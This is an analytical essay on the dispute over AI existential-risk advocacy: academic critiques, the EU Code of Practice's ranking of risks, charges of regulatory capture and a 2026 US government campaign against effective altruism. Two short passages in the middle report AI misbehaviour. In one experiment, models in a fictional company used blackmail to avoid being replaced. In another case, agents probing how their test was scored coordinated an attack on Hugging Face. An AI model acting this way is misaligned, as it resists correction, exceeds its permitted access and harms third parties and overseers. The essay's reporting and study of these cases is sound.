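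Warnings of extinction may not influence AI policy mainly through public opinion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The researchers take extinction seriously and want the public to press for regulation, so they had no reason to hope for that result. They also point out that when voters pay little attention to a subject, elites and institutions largely decide the policy. Warnings of extinction could therefore change what ministers discuss even if they don't move the public.

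The clearest case is the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one covered effects on society. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave the example of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, interprets this as a question about whose safety the word "safety" covers. Swoboda and colleagues answer that an international meeting naturally deals with global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of one meeting's agenda, although it implies that the agenda had limited room. During the summit, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on work that included AI's present harms. No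 comparable study has tracked legislators' time or research budgets before and after extinction became a prominent topic.

### Speculation about future systems

Critics who don't make the charge of distraction can still argue that the danger is imaginary. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the academic literature, is the fullest recent attempt to show this. The reviewers searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 publications. Removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject left 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three reviewers.

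Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define dangerous AI by comparing it with people, or by properties such as consciousness and sentience, without explaining how software would acquire them. AGI is "notoriously ill-defined", yet papers often attach dates and probabilities to it. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving within a few years. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look like measurements. They also found that almost no paper considers the chips, investment and politics on which AI development depends. They conclude that policymakers should not prioritise these scenarios.

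Loi and colleagues argue that the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated from repeated trials, as a coin's bias can. Surveys of AI researchers therefore collect opinions, and multiplying those opinions by billions of lives produces a figure that still rests on opinion. The opinions also differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Sceptics may be less worried because they know less, as the survey suggests, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about AI safety.

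The review's warning about the philosophical literature is fair, but the review is weak evidence about the organisations that work on governance. Its search terms select papers about extinction, and the databases it searched leave out the preprints and company reports in which researchers publish most tests of AI models. Some EA-linked researchers do study material constraints. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of the chips for a training run, and IAPS works on tracking where chips go.

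Numerical estimates can also make an argument easier to attack. A reader who doubts Luca Righetti's estimate of deaths from AI-assisted epidemics can change its assumptions and recalculate. Bareis and colleagues prefer to judge futures by their "plausibility", which is harder to check.

Defenders also appeal to precaution. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), by the philosopher and CSER co-founder Huw Price, replies to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Price argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. A yearly chance of one in 100,000 that AI kills all eight billion people alive amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year, not counting future generations, and few governments would ignore an industrial hazard of that size.

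The principle is sound, but it justifies less than some of its users want. It gives a reason to investigate a danger, and perhaps to pay for cheap safeguards. A legislator cannot use it alone to decide whether to require an annual audit or ban a class of models, because that depends on what those measures cost and whether they work. Applying the principle also requires a rough estimate of the danger's probability, which critics say nobody has.

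The evidence has also changed since Bareis and colleagues ran their search. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The next month it published an experiment in which models from several developers, acting as agents in a fictional company, sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave them few other options, so the experiment shows what models can do under pressure but gives little indication of how often they would do it.

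In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face the previous month, which nobody had designed. The agents were apparently trying to find out how the test they were taking was scored. The attack showed that AI agents can pursue an aim their developer did not intend, coordinate with one another and break into a real company's systems in the process. It falls well short of showing that such agents would seek power for its own sake or that people would be unable to stop them, and the further steps to extinction still rest on argument. But critics who ask governments to concentrate on harms that have already happened now have to count this attack among those harms.

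### The charge of a eugenic inheritance

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, object to the ideas behind the research. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) they group seven movements under one acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of the seven look forward to a future in which technology transforms human life. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that eugenicists' contempt for people they considered inferior survives in the effort to build AGI. They also argue that developers use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

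Part of this history is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom was a leading transhumanist before he founded FHI, which began with work on the ethics of human enhancement.

Other links are weaker. Effective altruism also draws on the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments about global poverty, and the practice of donating malaria nets does not come from eugenics. Treating all these people as one movement can also hide their disagreements. Bareis and colleagues say that the investor Marc Andreessen helped to bring existential risk into American policymaking. However, *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses his manifesto as its example of the opposite camp, the accelerationists, who regard caution about AI as an obstacle to progress.

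Even if the whole family tree is correct, it does not show that governments are wrong to make developers test whether their models can help someone build a biological weapon. That depends on whether the danger is real, whether the tests detect it and what they cost. In 2023 Gebru herself campaigned for the AI Act to cover general-purpose systems, a rule that FLI also wanted. She and Torres recommend that developers build AI systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly, instead of trying to build AGI. This is a serious proposal, and its merits do not depend on Huxley's beliefs either.

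The history of eugenics gives a reason to look for particular mistakes. Eugenicists were confident they knew what a better humanity would be like. Researchers who count the loss of humanity's "potential" as an existential risk also need some idea of what that potential is, and people may reasonably ask where they got it. The question matters much less for rules meant to prevent harms that almost everyone wants to avoid, such as rules about pathogens. Most of the standards that EA-linked organisations have worked on are of this kind.

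### Who decides which risks matter

Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER developed that worry from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021) they argue that the most influential way of studying existential risk, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", depends on moral views that few people share. Everyone would suffer from a catastrophe, and everyone might have to live with the measures taken to prevent one. A small group that values a vast technological future far more than other people do may accept dangerous measures, such as sweeping surveillance, to protect that future. Cremer and Kemp think such a group should not define existential risks on humanity's behalf.

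Effective altruists come mostly from a narrow demographic group. In the movement's own 2020 survey, about seven in ten respondents were men, three-quarters were white and four-fifths were under 35. The survey was voluntary, so the figures are approximate. Jehn and colleagues found that researchers who publish on existential risk are a similarly narrow group.

Demographic similarity matters only if a different group would judge the risks differently, and some evidence suggests it would. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. People with less to gain from the technology may well have different worries from the young, educated men who dominate the field.

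Cremer and Kemp propose separating research on how catastrophes might happen from arguments about why extinction would be bad, so that people could study how catastrophes happen without accepting any view of the far future. They also want the field to borrow methods from established risk assessment, recruit more widely and submit its policy recommendations to democratic judgement. In an accompanying post, Cremer urged effective altruists to fund their critics, protect whistleblowers and give members more say over grants. Giving members more say would most directly affect the concentration of power among donors.

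Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, suggest redefining AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, whether the harm comes from a biased hiring tool or a terrorist attack. The definition matters because it affects whom officials treat as experts and invite to meetings. If GovAI had used this definition in 2023, it would have invited a very different group of experts to take part in its survey of expert opinion.

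The usual reply is that experts, such as epidemiologists, need not be representative of the public, and that elected politicians make the final decisions. The Illinois House, for example, passed its frontier AI bill with no votes against. The reply also points out that AlgorithmWatch's staff are unelected. This is a good reply on factual questions, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. It is less convincing on how to rank that risk against mass surveillance, which is partly a matter of values. Legislators can also vote only on the proposals put before them.

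A broader group of experts does not produce a clear ranking either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for the period from 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 per cent, the centralisation of power by 23.5 per cent and disinformation by 22.1 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. This disagreement gives regulators little basis for a short list of compulsory risks, though standards bodies may have to write one anyway.

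### How the EU Code ranks risks

The EU's Code of Practice contains such a list: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Three of these resemble concerns near the top of the experts' list, but the centralisation of power, which came second, is not among the four. Nor are risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The final text only partly reversed the third draft's demotion of discrimination:

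| Version | Loss of control | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Main list | Main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Main list | Secondary list, for possible consideration |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Every signatory must assess it | A signatory must assess it if it identifies it as a systemic risk of its model |

Civil society groups protested about the third draft in a letter published by the digital rights organisation CDT (2025). They complained that fundamental rights appeared only "on an informational basis", with no indication of where a developer should start looking. They also pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, written by a much larger group of experts, did recognise risks to fundamental rights.

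The final text is somewhat stronger. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, signatories must list possible risks under headings that include fundamental rights and harm to society. If a developer identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it must reduce that risk to an acceptable level, as it would for cyberattacks. But the developer initially decides whether discrimination is a systemic risk, whereas it must always include biological weapons. Two companies with nearly identical models could therefore reach different conclusions about discrimination, and only one of them would have to assess it fully.

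The difference can be defended on legal grounds. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models, not to the systems that other companies build with them, and much discrimination depends on how an employer or a bank uses a system. The AI Act deals with those uses through its rules for high-risk systems. JTC 21's draft standard on risk management almost reverses the Code's priorities, as its annex on rights suggests. The Code concentrates on catastrophe and the draft standard on discrimination, so reading only one would give the impression that European regulators had neglected the other risk.

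The two sets of rules take effect at different times because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. A developer that has signed the Code must already check whether its newest model could escape human control, but a company selling software that ranks job applicants does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. For now, rejected applicants have to rely on older anti-discrimination laws and data protection rules.

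## Criticism of the organisations' influence and the political reaction

Critics on the American right object more to who gains from the new rules than to which harms the rules cover. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article about him. Regulatory capture means companies turn regulation to their own advantage, usually against smaller competitors. Sacks and others also accuse EA-linked groups of secretly coordinating the campaign for such rules.

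### How safety rules could favour large companies

Critics who allege regulatory capture argue that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If safety tests, security staff and an annual audit cost every AI developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a newsletter article hostile to the AI safety movement, predicts that such costs would shut smaller competitors out of the market. The commentator Erick Erickson argues in *The Resurgent Doomers* that Anthropic was burning cash ahead of its stock-market listing and wanted Washington to hold competitors back before Meta's open models caught up.

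Delays in approval could also favour established companies over newcomers. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, because he expected developers to have to wait for every new model to be tested and approved. Large companies would have to wait too, but those with a model already on sale would have income in the meantime, unlike newcomers.

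The state laws protect small developers more than the charge suggests. Their compute thresholds exclude developers that cannot afford very large training runs, and Illinois puts its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, so the company with $50 million in the example would escape those duties. A company just above that revenue threshold would spend 1 per cent of its revenue on the same $5 million bill, still a hundred times the largest company's share. The laws may therefore discourage a challenger about to reach the frontier, but they do not obstruct an ordinary start-up. Sacks's objection to a queue is stronger, but it applies to a proposed federal regulator. None of the three states requires approval before release.

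The opposition of large companies to some safety rules is evidence against the claim that such rules mainly protect them. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code. That claim fits 2026 better, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill and Sam Altman endorsed Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. Such support is consistent with regulatory capture but does not prove it, because a company may also support a rule that it already meets, or prefer one predictable rule to several unpredictable ones.

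### Anthropic's ties to the movement

Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, but people close to him are. Holden Karnofsky, his sister Daniela's husband, was once his roommate and now works at Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried was an early investor in the company, as an AFP explainer in Hong Kong's The Standard notes. Another AFP story, Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), describes Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Émile Torres calls the company "basically an EA organization" and worries about the billions that its listing could bring the movement.

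These ties give some donors and researchers a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, and for a few of them that reason is financial. To show that EA-linked groups serve the company, a critic would need cases in which a group changed its position to suit it. Most of the public cases are evidence against this. METR's policy director criticised Anthropic when it dropped its pledge to pause. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office, where protesters demanded an end to the AI race. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had joined Sacks in questioning some safety groups' motives. The groups told TechCrunch that this was an attempt to intimidate critics.

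In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their employees from talking about extinction, which makes little sense if the warnings are marketing. This is a fair point about employees who resigned in order to speak, but it is weaker for Anthropic as a whole, because its chief executive publishes such warnings himself. Fortune (2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, publicly put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. A company might want to control who gives these warnings and still profit from them.

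### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Eva Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organisations that promote strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to it. She attributes much of their funding to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

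The figure of a billion is about right even if it counts only gifts and promises up to about 2023. But most of that was Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency to FLI, so Weiss-Blatt's description of Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor is right only if it excludes that gift or includes later grants. More importantly, the total covers technical research as well as advocacy, and a grant to study how language models work is hard to describe as propaganda.

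Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the billionaires' main concern. The research by Trippenbach and colleagues supports him, as it found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising people.

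Open Philanthropy responded that it funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view that AI poses unprecedented risks. Adelstein thought the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks suggested. Neither disputed in their replies that a few donors pay for much of the field. Sacks also has interests at stake, since he has a venture capital firm and close ties to other technology investors.

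### The campaign of September 2026

The administration's attacks began within days of Amodei's essay of 12 September. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax, according to Scribner. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that on 16 September an account linked to the department said the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) says that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy.

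The campaign then turned to Anthropic and its CEO, Amodei. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported an effort to make him the face of AI "doomerism". A White House memo circulated in the same week called effective altruism catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*. The memo also accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", an allusion to their work on animal welfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the movement used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military, probably referring to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

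Officials were right that EA donors had helped build the AI safety field and that several people close to Anthropic's leaders were effective altruists. But these facts did not support their inference that the danger itself was a hoax. The July attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of its investigators' views on philanthropy. The administration had not always dismissed the subject, either. In June it issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum, which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took as signs of a more cautious approach.

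Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. They point to the administration's fear of losing ground to China and of a fall in AI shares. If that was the aim, the campaign had little visible success. In a *Politico* poll they cite, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one September week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Neither poll can separate the effect of the campaign from that of the warnings that provoked it.

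Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded to AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and said it could explain them better. He also said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, since global health and development have received much more money for many years. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired the movement, at first took the department's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. These replies correct a caricature of the movement but do not address the more serious complaint that its AI donors have too much influence on policy.

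Effective altruism also drew criticism from the left. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* mocked the administration's attack but argued that the philosophy gives the very rich a moral excuse to amass wealth and power.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Guidelight

In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a student publication, made the most detailed accusation of coordination. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It presented an open letter by AI company employees, a researcher's resignation, Amodei's essay and the response to the Hugging Face attack as parts of a single operation.

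The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. The Review counts 1,300 signatories, whereas Fortune, writing in September, gives more than 1,100, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist. The Review calls the letter a demand to slow AI development, but Fortune says the signatories asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" it. The request Fortune describes is milder, because a government could build such tools without using them.

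Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. The Review quotes a statement that names both, so their help was hardly secret. It then tries to tie them to effective altruism and to Anthropic. Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight with Steven Adler, does have a clear tie to the movement. He has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and worked at Longview Philanthropy. Several of the other links are much weaker:

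| Link the Review reports | What it is supposed to suggest | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Longview, where Hedley was a director in 2024 and 2025, received $17.9m from the FTX Future Fund | A tie to Bankman-Fried's money | The fund closed in 2022, before Hedley held that post |
| Adler donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from Public First, a group funded mainly by Anthropic | A tie to Anthropic | Adler gave money to the committee and received none from Anthropic |
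| Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | A tie to EA through its founder | A former employer's beliefs say little about Adler's |
| SFF and FLI fund Encode, and Tallinn founded and leads both | Control by one EA donor | Tallinn co-founded FLI with others, and Max Tegmark was its president during its campaign on the AI Act |

The Review also lists the connections of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, had worked for Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood. That is relevant to the investigators' independence. But OpenAI chose to bring in these outside investigators, and the Review's detail about whom Redwood's founder used to date has no bearing on their findings.

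In a small field, shared funders are weak evidence of coordination, which has to be shown by what people did together. If 80 per cent of AI safety organisations had received money from at least one of four donors, two organisations picked at random would both have such money 64 per cent of the time, even if they had never spoken to each other.

The Review's best evidence of this kind concerns Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his explanation on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts, including that of Encode's general counsel, reposted him within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly prepared his announcement, and some people probably knew about it in advance. Such preparation is normal for someone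 who wants publicity and does not show that the same people arranged the July letter or Amodei's essay.

The order of events is also evidence against a single plan. On 23 July, five days before the letter, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in response to the Hugging Face attack. The Review notes that Anthropic ranks second among donors to Lieu's campaign committee, but a politician could respond to such an attack without a donor's encouragement. Fortune counts at least five safety-motivated departures or group statements from leading AI companies since 2023, so the summer's protests had precedents.

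The Review prints no response from Hedley, Adler, Encode or the investigators. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP in November that it is good that the movement has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold. A movement without a leader can still contain groups that coordinate closely, as campaigners usually do. The Review has documented a network of acquaintances and shared donors, and at least one planned media launch, but its claim that there is a hidden purpose behind them is speculation.

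### Money and access on each side

Both sides say they are outspent. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026 and claimed a total of $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, gives figures for Europe, some from Corporate Europe Observatory.

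| Measure | Industry | Safety groups or civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign money, United States, to spring 2026 | Over $75m reported and $140m claimed by Leading the Future | Public First, funded mainly by Anthropic; the Review gives no sum |
| Senior European Commission meetings on AI, 2023 | 84 of 97, including 10 with Google | 12 with civil society of all kinds, and one with academics |
| Philanthropy for work on existential risk from AI, all years to late 2025 | Not applicable | Over $1bn, by Weiss-Blatt's count |

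The rows measure different things. The $1 billion accumulated over many years and paid for salaries, computing and academic research, while Leading the Future raised its money to win elections. The campaign figures also leave out what companies spend on lobbyists. Industry is also divided, since Anthropic funds a group that supports candidates and favours regulation. EA donors probably have the advantage in funding research about AI policy. Industry had seven times as many meetings with the Commission as civil society, and most of the civil society groups that met it were probably not EA-linked.

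The number of people is also small. The CeSIA essay estimates that about 45 organisations and 500 people work on AI safety governance, with 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States. If that ratio held for all 500, about 110 would be advocates. By comparison, the UN's climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers by 2025.

### Criticism from inside the field

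Some people in the field think it failed to build public support because it relied on access to powerful people. Transformer argues that for years the field's members preferred closed-door meetings and long blog posts to public campaigns. They feared that publicity might start a race to build dangerous AI, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did help to inspire OpenAI's founding. But when the public became angry about AI, populist politicians and industry lobbyists were better placed to respond to that anger.

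In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about two years earlier, respondents named insularity and overly theoretical argument among the field's main mistakes. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Filan of METR made points similar to Sacks's. Ngo said that outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when their actions look like deliberate power-seeking. Filan asked what people would think if climate activists had founded the three biggest oil companies.

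Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, wants the field to join forces with people who care about jobs, surveillance and children. Anton Leicht, the critic of Washington's advocacy groups, disagrees because he fears that a broad movement would drop extinction risk for causes that attract crowds, such as stopping data centres, and damage the field's reputation for expertise. The Center for AI Safety ran into one of the risks when it hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

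The CeSIA essay also blames self-censorship. Its author writes that almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely to him about existential risk obscure the subject in public. CeSIA removed the page on risks from its website, which he now regrets. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission to an international consultation. CeSIA declined to sign it. Of the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover".

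This admission supports the critics' suspicion more than anything in the Review's article does. An official cannot properly weigh a group's paper on incident reporting without knowing that the group's staff mainly fear extinction. The admission is evidence that the groups conceal their motives, but not that they have a secret plan. By this account, they are so cautious that they often fail to promote their main concern.

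Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy defended the quieter approach in an EA Forum post under the username lukeprog. He credited most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who had worked for years "mostly behind-the-scenes". His examples include the AI safety institutes, the draft EU Code and company safety policies. As a funder, he has an interest in that conclusion, but the ways the organisations influenced the Code and Anthropic's first policy support it. The approach is more vulnerable where governments change, as the changes to the American institute under Trump show.

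Public attention later brought access to lawmakers that expertise had not. Soares used to struggle to get their attention. He said that after Coxon's resignation, a meeting he had arranged with one member of Congress grew to include at least six, who came with urgent questions.

### What had changed by December 2026

Some changes that could be credited to the September campaign began before it. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI, the clearest known case of someone losing a federal post over ties to Anthropic, happened in April. Officials gave other reasons for the later changes at the centre. The White House kept dealing with Anthropic even at the height of the campaign. Trump signed his accord with the company and five others on 29 September, five days after Curi and Caputo's report. The accord calls for external auditors, which could create work for some of the groups that his officials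 had been attacking.

The effort to override state AI laws began even earlier. In 2025 Congress left provisions to do so, known as pre-emption, out of two bills. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Mondaq, the order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some leftover broadband funding from states that had them. It called for a federal law to replace conflicting state rules, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

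An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and this one was aimed first at rules on discrimination, with Colorado's law named as an example. It also targets laws that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and a company could try to use that provision against the duty to publish a safety framework. In March 2026 the administration included pre-emption among seven priorities in its recommendations to Congress (Genevieve Smith, *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC accused it of promoting corporate interests over the public's (*White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People*, 2026). Illinois passed its law on frontier AI anyway, so the number of state laws that Sacks's allies dislike grew during the first year of the federal effort to remove them.

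Organisations had also begun to distance themselves from EA before the campaign. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In an interview published on 3 September 2026, Alexander Berger told Ben Smith that the EA label had "a lot of baggage" and that many of Coefficient's staff came from outside the movement. But he endorsed EA's goal and said Coefficient funds much of the movement's infrastructure. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which cannot easily drop the name, chose to be more open. Robinson said in November that people were curious about the movement and that it was "on an up", citing attendance at its October conference in New York.

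The dispute has done less to get groups to disclose their funders, although hidden money is central to the charge of coordination. None of the seven priorities in the March recommendations concerns who pays for policy research, and the December order regulates states and AI developers. A rule that made non-profits name their main donors would let officials check claims like the Review's. It would also reveal any AI companies and investors that fund groups on the other side.
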